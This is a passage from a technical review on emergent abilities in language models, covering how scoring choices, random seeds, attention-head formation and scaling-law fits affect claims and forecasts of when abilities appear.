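Du and colleagues tested only base models, so their findings may not apply to instruction-tuned ones. They cite earlier work by Tay and colleagues in which models of different architectures had the same pretraining loss but performed differently after further training. Equal loss therefore does not guarantee an equal gain from tuning. Comparing losses also cannot resolve the conflict between FLAN and T0, because their base models had different pretraining objectives and their losses are not comparable.

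### Which scores to report together

No single score can show whether an ability is absent, how steeply it rises and whether partial progress came first. Researchers can cover these questions by reporting several scores from the same set of answers:

| Score | What it reveals | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match or accuracy | Whether the model can do the task | Chance level, number of questions and margin of error |
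| Accuracy on each step | Which part of the task the model fails | The score of an answer produced by a shortcut, such as a random number of the right length |
| Probability of the correct option | Progress too small to change the model's choices | Probabilities of the wrong options and the guessing baseline |
| Loss on the reference answer | Changes on tasks where nearly every answer is wrong | Loss on plausible wrong answers in the same format |

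The number of questions matters especially when a score is zero. If a model gets none of 100 questions right, its true accuracy could still be as high as 3 percent. With 3,000 questions, the upper limit is 0.1 percent.

Researchers should plot scores against parameters, training tokens, compute and loss, with loss measured in bits per byte on the same text for every model. If the threshold for an ability falls at the same loss across model sizes but not at the same parameter count, training a smaller model for longer will probably give it the ability. If models with equal loss still score differently, the cause is more likely to be their data, architecture or training method.

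These choices can change the apparent effect of instruction tuning. Suppose answers have 10 tokens and tuning raises p, the probability of getting each token right, by 0.1 in every model. In a small model, raising p from 0.4 to 0.5 lifts exact match from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. In a large model, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts exact match from 11 to 35 percent. Tuning would seem to help only large models, even though p rose equally in both.

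This effect could exaggerate a threshold like FLAN's, but it cannot explain why tuning lowered the scores of FLAN's small models, because p^L always rises when p does. But on multiple-choice tests, accuracy can fall while the average probability of the correct option rises, if the model gives that option more probability on hard questions it still gets wrong and narrowly misses some questions it used to get right. Comparing the option probabilities before and after tuning at each model size would show whether the small models had really become worse at the tasks.

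## Tracking when an ability appears across training runs

Even with a well-chosen score, a graph with one model per size can't separate the effect of size from random variation between training runs. A second run at the same size but with a different seed may produce an ability that the first model lacks.

### Why one run per size is weak evidence

Suppose a share p of the training runs at a given model size produce a model with the ability. The chance that none of n independent runs produces one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 30 percent, that chance is 70 percent for a single run and about 3 percent for ten runs.

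Luck can also make a gradual improvement look like a jump. In a hypothetical example with four model sizes, 10, 30, 70 and 90 percent of training runs succeed, from smallest to largest. A researcher who trains one model at each size has about a 74 percent chance of seeing every model fail up to some size and every larger one succeed. The apparent threshold could fall between any two neighboring sizes. In most of the other cases, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

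### Runs of one size that split into two groups

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small decoders, changing only the seed between models of the same size. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the team then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The team trained 200 models at each size, increasing the size by either adding layers or widening them.

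All the smallest models failed. At many larger sizes, the models split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As size increased further, the share of successful runs and the accuracy of the successful models both rose, mostly gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size, and a researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have seen that jump.

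The first successes appeared quite abruptly, at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in the other. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. In a similar counting experiment, one-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths seen in training but never managed longer sequences, however wide the layer was. So a real minimum model size can exist, but it may be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

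The models still formed two groups when the team scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens. This measure has no cutoff between right and wrong, so the split does not come from exact-match scoring.

A drop in the success rate across training runs can make larger models look worse. In the counting experiment, average accuracy fell and then rose as the layers became wider. The successful models kept improving throughout, but the average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

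The evidence from real language models is less direct, because pretraining them hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 500-million-parameter base model, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random parameters. They then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. Guessing on MMLU gives a score of about 25 percent. With 5 percent exam questions in the mixture, most models scored near zero. With 10 percent, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25 percent or more. With more than 20 percent, every model scored around or above the guessing level. When the researchers used the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every model reached that level with only 10 percent exam questions.

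The group near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so this experiment mostly shows variation in learning to reply with a valid letter. The models also shared nearly all their pretrained parameters. We can't tell from these results how often a complete pretraining run would fail.

A grammar experiment, in which the team trained every model from scratch, avoids the second problem. The models had to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can't swim will run", the correct question is "Will the dog that can't swim run?" A model that has learned only to move the first auxiliary verb writes "Can't the dog that swim will run?" The training questions fitted both this rule and the correct one. Most models with three layers scored around 70 percent on sentences that distinguish the rules. Adding layers made the models more consistent. With six layers, most scored 100 percent, but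 some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

### Averages that hardly change between runs

Scores on broad benchmarks vary much less from run to run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined each model's starting parameters and the order of its training documents. Accuracy was similar across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs were abnormal. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked.

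However, models with similar average scores can have different abilities. The team measured how much the answers of two models of the same size agreed, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The value settled at about 0.5. Two models may therefore get nearly equal scores partly by answering different questions correctly, so a stable benchmark average does not show that every underlying skill is stable.

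Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found small differences between training runs of larger models. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting parameters. On HellaSwag, the models averaged 70.1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, they averaged 11.9 percent with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

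All ten models scored near chance on MMLU, averaging 25.9 percent. The same models averaged 37.5 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities of each option's full text instead of its letter. The exam format, rather than the seeds, understated what the models knew, and it may also contribute to the flat stretch that Du and colleagues found on MMLU.

The team then trained a model with 13 billion parameters on the same mixture. Its score in the usual format jumped after about 800 billion tokens. Because this model was also larger, we can't attribute the difference entirely to longer training. Still, adding more runs that stopped at 210 billion tokens would not have shown what happens at 800 billion.

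### What changes inside the model

To explain why an ability appears at different times in different runs, researchers have looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and the earlier ones, then passes on a weighted average of the information at those positions. These weights make up the head's attention pattern.

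Copying a sequence shows how two heads can work together. The model has to continue this text with 9:

```
1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
```

A previous-token head looks one position back from each token. At the first 9, it records that the previous token was 8. At the final 8, another head, called an induction head, finds the 9 that followed the earlier 8 and makes 9 more likely as the next token. Induction heads matter beyond copying because *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that they form abruptly early in training, just as models become much better at learning from their prompts.

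In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues tracked four simple tasks through the same 50 Pythia runs. The models had to copy a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and identify which of two people received something. Each main test used a single prompt, and a model counted as having the ability if its most probable next token was correct at the end of training.

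All ten models learned to copy the string at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, but some of the smaller models never did. The larger models also learned earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds. When the ability appeared, the probability of the correct token rose sharply from one saved checkpoint to the next. This probability is a continuous measure, so a cutoff for counting answers as correct can't explain the sharp rise.

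"Sharply" here is relative to the whole training run. After the earliest part of training, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart, so the probability could have risen gradually between two checkpoints, although that interval is only 0.7 percent of the 143,000-step run.

To test whether attention patterns caused the change, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved a prompt with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded each head's attention weights. They then ran it through the earlier model, replacing one head's attention weights with the recorded ones and keeping all other parameters the same, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

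Replacing the attention patterns of the 16 most helpful heads at once recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could use the right information once its heads attended to the right positions. In this sense, the ability was close to appearing one checkpoint before it did.

The intervention is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, but it did not give the earlier model a general skill. The researchers copied attention patterns that the later model had computed for that prompt, and they chose the 16 heads by how much each helped on that same prompt. On a new prompt, the earlier model would again have to find the right positions by itself.

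The ability also appeared at different points in training depending on which prompt was used to test it. All ten models with 410 million parameters solved the main copying prompt, but only seven solved every prompt in a follow-up test. In those seven, the heads that helped most on different prompts overlapped more than chance would predict, though the overlap was often small. Testing with a single prompt can help locate a change inside a model, but it can also make the skill seem more reliable than it is.

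Experiments with artificial data suggest why larger models succeed more often. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to compute each output bit from a few hidden positions in the input. Longer inputs made the positions harder to find, and adding attention heads helped. When the researchers directed the heads toward the correct positions, the models learned almost immediately. The researchers suggest that each head is a separate search for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. It is not yet known whether this explains more advanced abilities or applies to models above a billion parameters.

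### Predicting the onset from training settings

Induction heads themselves appear at much the same point in every run. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of sequences per training step, B, and the number of tokens in each sequence, C. The number of training tokens at which the heads began to form followed the formula

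$$N_{\text{onset}} = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the number of sequences per step multiplies the number of tokens needed to reach the onset by about 1.5. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size had no significant effect, and the onset varied little among three seeds for six of the settings.

Random seeds evidently matter more for some abilities than for others. Induction heads may form reliably because ordinary text contains many repeated word pairs that a model can predict by copying. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on text with fewer repetitions, the heads were weaker, and at the lowest level of repetition they did not form.

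### Forecasting the onset from a precursor

A formula based on training settings gives the same forecast for every seed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the differences between seeds by watching for previous-token heads, which form before the induction heads that depend on them.

Howe first examined public checkpoints of five Pythia models. In all five, induction appeared between 1.07 billion and 2.1 billion tokens. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues gives about 0.8 billion for Pythia's settings. The two studies define the onset differently, but the formula could also have a sizable error for a particular model, despite a correlation of 0.986 over a very wide range of settings.

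The Pythia models shared their training settings and acquired the ability between the same two checkpoints, so Howe could not use them to test whether its timing is predictable for individual seeds. Howe instead trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language. An alarm triggered when a head's previous-token score reached 0.10. The ability counted as present once the model's loss was at least 2 nats lower on repeated tokens than on new ones in two consecutive evaluations.

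The alarms came in almost the same order as the models acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning time was 975 steps, about 15 percent of the time the ability took to appear. A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. It mostly detected the change as it was happening, so a high correlation is not enough to show that a forecast is useful.

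All 30 models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a constant prediction of step 6,500 would have been off by at most 900 steps. The precursor narrowed the forecast to a 300-step window, which contained the onset in all 15 runs held back for testing. Howe then fixed the rule before applying it to new runs. The window contained the onset for all ten wider models and for nine of ten models trained on a different artificial language.

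A precursor can also form because it helps the model in some other way. Howe designed a language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even when nothing repeats. In ten runs where the models could not develop induction, previous-token heads formed anyway, and the simple alarm was wrong all ten times.

A stricter alarm also required a slight improvement in predicting repeated tokens at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in those ten runs, which is encouraging, but the underlying false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 26 percent. In ten other runs on the same language, where induction did develop, the stricter alarm ranked the onset times perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

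The fixed warning time of 975 steps also failed under other training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3 percent of the time to onset, which gives a proportional forecast:

$$t_{\text{onset}} \approx \frac{t_{\text{alarm}}}{0.843} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

For an alarm at step 5,000, the forecast is step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. This range is much wider than the original 300-step window because it is proportional. The rule was right in all five runs of a further test with a new learning rate.

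These forecasts are impressive, but they cover one simple ability in very small models. The method depends on knowing which internal change comes before the ability, and Howe points out that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. To use the method for instruction following, researchers would first have to find a precursor and show that it does not form for unrelated reasons.

### The order in which skills appear

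Abilities may appear in a predictable order even when it is uncertain when each one will appear. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), using 91 tasks and base models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They evaluated about 20 checkpoints per model, spanning up to the first trillion training tokens.

The researchers used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model and task, they recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80 percent. They then compared the order in which the tasks passed this threshold across all 45 pairs of ten models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, followed by changes of letter case, then word form, and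 later translation and the harder composite tasks.

The correlation is high partly because the tasks range from trivial to difficult, and copying is easier than a chain of several operations for almost any language model. The order was also much less consistent when the researchers defined onset as a fraction of each model's own best score. A weak model can reach half of a very low best score early in training without being able to do the task. A fixed accuracy threshold is more meaningful for claims that a model lacks an ability.

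In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three it appeared before both. Testing the parts is therefore a useful check when a small model fails a composite task, but models do not always pass the parts first.

The team also tried to reconstruct a composite task's learning curve from those of other tasks. They represented each task by a vector of the model's internal activity and used the curves of the tasks with the most similar vectors. The average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models, where 1 means that the predicted and actual curves rise and fall together perfectly.

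This R² is a squared correlation, so it can be high even when the predicted accuracy is consistently too high or too low. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to make the predictions, R² for the largest model rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. The more accurate predictions evidently depended on curves from other composite tasks.

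The result shows that related tasks have related learning curves. It does not forecast an ability that has yet to appear, because the researchers built each vector from prompts that the model answered correctly and used the other tasks' scores from the whole training period. A developer who wanted advance warning would need a version of the method that works before the model can do the new task at all.

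### What "absent in small models" can mean

When a small model fails at a task, the ability may be impossible at that size, rare at that size, or late to appear in training. Counting may well be impossible for the one-layer models in the counting experiment, since every seed failed at every width. The split among larger models is an example of a rare ability, and the jump on MMLU after 800 billion tokens may be an example of a late one.

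A single failed run isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Running more seeds helps show whether success is rare, and training longer helps show whether it comes late. Even many failures show only that success is unlikely under the recipe used, so a claim that an ability is absent should state the training data, the number of tokens and the success rate that the experiment can rule out. The table gives the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, when every run has failed.

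| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Ten seeds are enough to show that an ability is uncommon at a given model size, but not that no run of that size can acquire it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two sizes, researchers need about 40 runs at each size if the true success rates are 30 and 60 percent, and about 350 at each if the rates are 30 and 40 percent.

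These numbers hold only if the test classifies each run correctly. A yes-or-no result becomes unreliable when scores are close to the cutoff. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), a study of small reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models, found that about ten pairs of runs could detect a 10-point difference in final success. Comparing yes-or-no results for whether each agent had "acquired" the task would have taken about a hundred pairs, because chance in the evaluation caused 76 percent of the variation in those results. The figures will differ for language models, but researchers can reduce the same problem by using more test questions and reporting each run's score alongside the yes-or-no result.

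### Seeds for tuning and the spacing of checkpoints

Instruction tuning adds another source of random variation. *Below the Noise Floor* (Sumit, Haque and Sadeque, 2026) reports results from tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the right software function for a request. Six ordinary tuning runs averaged 82.6 percent. Five runs with different seeds, in which the model was also trained to imitate a larger one, scored 31.5, 48.7, 62.2, 81.1 and 82.0 percent. Depending on the seed, a single run could have suggested that the added training made almost no difference or that it lowered the score by about 51 points. The training set had only 515 examples, and tuning on a larger set may give more stable results.

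Repeating only the tuning does not remove the luck of pretraining. Suppose that researchers pretrain a base models and tune each one b times. If the gain from tuning varies with standard deviation σ_pre between base models and σ_tune between tuning runs, the standard error of the average gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2}{a}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{tune}}^2}{ab}}$$

If σ_pre is 3 points and σ_tune is 4 (invented values), tuning one base model ten times gives a standard error of 3.3 points. Spreading those ten runs evenly across five base models lowers it to 1.8 points. Pretraining costs far more than tuning, so researchers will often have only one base model, and their result then applies only to that model, not to models of that size in general.

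The right spacing of checkpoints depends on when the ability appears. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints in the first billion tokens, starting at 250,000 tokens, because induction heads form early. They point out that the first public checkpoint of the OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to show them forming. Early checkpoints are of little use for an ability that appears after hundreds of billions of tokens. A practical approach is to space checkpoints closely at first and more widely later, then rerun the training around any jump to save extra ones.

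Researchers should also check whether the ability lasts. Baherwani and colleagues saved time by testing only some checkpoints, assuming that a model that had solved a prompt would continue to solve it. This held for their prompts. But Howe found that the induction heads of one 70-million-parameter Pythia model weakened considerably late in training. Testing only the final checkpoint could miss an ability that a small model acquired and then lost.

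Researchers could use the ten-seed Pythia collection to test instruction tuning directly in models of up to 410 million parameters. They could tune all ten base models at each size on the same data, repeat each tuning run with several seeds, and measure the gain on held-out tasks. If the gain were zero or negative in nearly every run at the smaller sizes and positive in most runs at the larger ones, that would be much stronger evidence of a threshold than results from one model per size.

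## Forecasting a larger model's abilities from smaller models

Repeated runs show how often models of a given size acquire an ability, but a developer wants to know what a much larger model will be able to do before paying to train it. This is easier to forecast when the small models already score above chance, because the forecaster can extend the curve of their scores. If they all score at chance, the forecaster has to predict where scores will start to rise, and the small models' scores contain almost no information about that.

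### The two-step forecast

Forecasters usually predict a larger model's task score from its predicted loss. They fit one formula that relates loss to model size, training text or compute, and another that relates task score to loss. They then put the planned model's size into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used small models to forecast the abilities of two base models from the OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models on the same data mixture, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size. Training the whole ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two large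 models. If compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model used about 80 times as much as the most compute-intensive model on the ladder, and the 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much.

The loss in this case was the loss on the correct answers to the test questions, in bits per byte. The first formula was

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

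where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fit supplies the other five values. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the training text grows. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Keeping N and D separate lets the formula distinguish a small model trained for a long time from a large one trained briefly with the same compute.

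The second formula is an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

Accuracy stays near b while the loss is high, climbs fastest when the loss is near L₀, and levels off near a + b. Because accuracy rises as loss falls, k is negative. Bhagia and colleagues fitted this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder. They added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy because the small models were too weak on some tests to show where the curve levels off.

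The table gives the error of each forecast as a percentage of the true value.

| Test | 7B: loss | 7B: accuracy | 13B: loss | 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| SocialIQA | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7 | 4.2 | 18.5 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3 | 10.6 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3 | 9.4 | 16.0 | 11.4 |
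| ARC-Challenge | 7.0 | 16.9 | 9.4 | 17.5 |

On the first four tests, the accuracy forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both models. Across all eight tests, the average error was about 4 points. This is a good result for a set of small models that took so little compute to train.

Both steps introduced errors. On OpenBookQA the loss forecast was almost exact, so nearly all the error came from the S-curve. On the two ARC tests, the first formula overestimated the loss, which made the accuracy forecast too low. Errors can also cancel. For BoolQ, a yes-or-no test that the team left out of its main eight because the results were noisy, the loss forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 11.4 percent and the S-curve by 4.3 percent, yet the combined forecast was off by only 1.8 percent. A forecaster who reported only the combined result would have seemed to understand BoolQ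 much better than they did.

Some of the failures were foreseeable. Across ten tests, forecasts were worse for those where a 1.3-billion-parameter ladder model's loss on them had fluctuated more over its last ten checkpoints (correlation 0.82). A developer can measure this fluctuation before training the large model and put less trust in the forecasts for tests where it is high.

These forecasts do not cover emergence in the usual sense. Bhagia and colleagues took each model's answer to be the option whose full text had the lowest loss. They avoided the exam format, in which a model answers with a letter, because models cannot use it until they have several billion parameters. Small models were already making progress in the format they chose, so the trend could be extrapolated to larger models.

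### How small errors grow

Two loss formulas can agree closely on small models but disagree on large ones. Suppose a forecaster trains models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and two formulas fit the results about equally well. In one formula, loss levels off at 1.0 as compute grows, and in the other it levels off at 0.5.

| Compute C | L = 1.0 + C^(−0.10) | L = 0.5 + 1.5 C^(−0.0613) |
|---|---|---|
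| 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 10 | 1.794 | 1.802 |
| 100 | 1.631 | 1.631 |
| 10,000 | 1.398 | 1.353 |

Within the range of the data, the formulas differ by at most about 0.01, which a change of random seed could easily produce. At 100 times the largest compute tested, they differ by 0.045.

*Small-Scale Experiments* found this problem in practice. The researchers fitted the loss formula separately to several sets of 128 training runs, using models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but then diverged, because their estimates of the floor varied widely. The choice of floor could also change which of two network designs looked better at large sizes. One design eventually overtook the other when the researchers let each have its own floor, but not when they assumed a common floor.

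Poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate, also cause errors. In the same study, no scaling law was visible with only 4 random combinations of settings per model size. The law was unreliable with 16 combinations, clear with 64, and accurate with 256. Small models are the most sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If researchers tune all sizes equally little, the smallest models will therefore tend to fall furthest short of their best performance, which makes the benefit of size look larger than it is.

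Fitting can go wrong even when the data are good. The loss formula above is best known from DeepMind's 2022 work on the Chinchilla model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published graphs and found that the reported formula did not fit them. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* describes a systematic bias in another method from the same work, which fits parabolas to results from models trained with equal compute. Many leading laboratories have used that method.

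The S-curve can then turn a small error in the loss forecast into a large error in the accuracy forecast. On a hypothetical four-option test with a floor of 25 percent, a ceiling of 100 percent, k = −8 and L₀ = 0.8, an error of 0.05 in the loss changes the accuracy forecast by about 7.5 points near the middle of the curve. At a loss of 1.4, where accuracy is still close to chance, the same error changes the forecast by about a quarter of a point.

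The flat part of the curve is therefore forgiving to forecast on, but it is a bad place to collect data. Suppose every small model has a loss of 1.4 or more, and compare two possible midpoints for the curve:

| Loss | Accuracy if L₀ = 0.8 | Accuracy if L₀ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (best small model) | 25.6% | 25.1% |
| 0.7 (planned large model) | 76.7% | 48.3% |

The forecaster would have to tell 25.6 percent from 25.1 percent to know which curve is right. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the forecaster cannot determine from the data whether the large model will score 77 percent or 48 percent.

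*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested a two-step forecast based on models that scored at the floor. The forecast was essentially a flat line at zero, and it was wrong by 16 to 24 percentage points. The researchers then assumed they had access to other models that could already do the task, and used these to fix the shape of the S-curve. That curve fitted well, but when they held out enough of the larger models, the first step, predicting loss from compute, became inaccurate. The paper proposes forecasting through a version of the test that includes hints, so that weaker models can score above the floor.

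### Why wrong answers matter

Even a perfect forecast of the loss on the correct answer does not determine the accuracy on a multiple-choice test, because the model's choice also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Consider one question with four options:

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.35 |
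| Probability of the other two options together | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Correct answer's share of the four options | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |

(The probabilities do not add up to 1 because a model also gives some probability to text that is not among the options.)

The larger model gives the correct answer a much higher probability, but it still chooses a wrong one. If the probability of the strongest wrong answer had stayed at 0.25, the same improvement would have raised accuracy on this question from 0 to 1. Even an exact forecast of the correct answer's probability, 0.30, would therefore not be enough to predict whether the model answers correctly.

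In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied how much this matters. The team included all three researchers who had called many emergent abilities a mirage the year before. The team tested five families of base models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it calculated the correlation between training compute and several scores.

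On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to about 40 percent when the researchers divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options, and it fell further when they used accuracy. The scores followed this order of predictability in at least 82 percent of comparisons across all the benchmarks and model families.

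The Brier score was somewhat more predictable than accuracy, but it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options, so it could not recover the strong relationship with compute. This limits what can be concluded from the 2023 mirage paper, because a smoother score can make a jump disappear from a graph without making the next model's score easier to forecast.

Averaging over many questions does not remove the difficulty either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer, so shifts on different questions do not simply cancel out.

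But correlations for single questions do not show how well researchers can forecast a model's score on a whole test. Bhagia and colleagues forecast scores on four multiple-choice tests to within 2 points using only the loss on correct answers. Their small and large models had the same training data, which may have kept the relationship between average loss and accuracy stable. Wrong options add error to the forecast, and the amount varies by test.

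In principle, forecasts should improve if they also model the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rise together, and suggested fitting a separate trend for every option of every question, but did not test this. Such trends could be very noisy, because the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version, replacing the loss on correct answers with a single loss that also took wrong answers into account. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the prediction error on ARC-Easy from 9.4 to 5.4 percent but raised it on MMLU from 1.3 to 18.3 percent.

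### Fine-tuning small models to find the onset

When all the available models score at chance, the forecaster needs some other sign of progress. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) obtained one by fine-tuning small models on the task itself, whereas the instruction tuning discussed so far holds the test task out. They wanted to predict when a larger base model will be able to do the task from a few examples in its prompt, without any tuning.

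They described the onset of an ability with a line that is flat and then bends:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

L is the pretraining loss and B is the score at chance. Once the loss falls below E, the ability appears and the score starts to rise with slope A. The forecaster wants to know E. Du and colleagues had found such thresholds by testing models on both sides of them, but Snell and colleagues wanted to predict them using only models that didn't yet have the ability.

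The models were checkpoints of the 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. The four tests were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (math problems) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). When prompted with examples, none of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints did appreciably better than chance on any of these tests, while the larger models did by the end of training.

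After fine-tuning, the scores followed the same bent line, but the bend came at a higher loss. Weaker models could now do the task. The shift was about the same for all three model sizes at a given loss, and it grew with the number of tuning examples. Snell and colleagues described it with the formula

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where D is the number of tuning examples and the fit supplies k, α and C. To forecast the onset for a prompted model, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt, in effect treating the prompt as a tiny tuning set.

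With invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.7, the formula gives:

| Examples | Loss at which the ability appears |
|---|---|
| 8,000, by fine-tuning | 2.15 |
| 2,000, by fine-tuning | 2.08 |
| 500, by fine-tuning | 2.01 |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.78 |

Suppose the best small model has a loss of 1.95. It still performs at chance when prompted, but the forecaster can fine-tune its checkpoints to observe the first three onsets, then use those onsets to estimate the fourth. The estimate depends heavily on the smallest tuning sets because they are closest in size to the few examples in a prompt. In the actual experiments, the smallest sets often contained a few hundred examples, and the fit gave them extra weight.

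Fine-tuning can also raise a score for trivial reasons. On GSM8K, a model that always gives the most common answer in the training data gets 2.6 percent of the questions right. The team therefore added a constant to the formula for tuned models to avoid counting this kind of gain as the ability.

They fitted the formula using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and checked it against the larger models. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true onset. They then removed the most capable 3-billion-parameter checkpoints from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed. The last column compares the compute of the first model that had the ability with the compute of the best model used in the earliest successful forecast.

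| Test | Error with all 3-billion checkpoints (nats) | How far ahead, in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

These are impressive results for models that show almost no sign of the ability when prompted. But the tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous. In another experiment, described below, Snell and colleagues estimated that 0.15 nats separated a 70-billion-parameter model from one with about 325 billion. The GSM8K forecast was also easier than the others because three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints had already passed the onset, judged by the larger models' results, although they scored below 3 percent. The team could still forecast accurately without those three.

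The forecasts were much less stable than they appear in the table. Each row below shows the error, in nats, after a change in the data used for the fit.

| Data used for the fit | MMLU | GSM8K | CoLA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.003 |
| Without the three smallest tuning sets | 0.001 | 0.005 | 1.513 | 0.988 |
| Without the last checkpoint | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.985 |
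| Without the last three checkpoints | 0.664 | 0.110 | 2.217 | 0.616 |
| Without the last four checkpoints | 2.308 | 0.044 | 1.039 | 0.581 |
| One random sample of each tuning set | 0.244 | 0.006 | 0.179 | 1.557 |
| A different random sample | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.035 |

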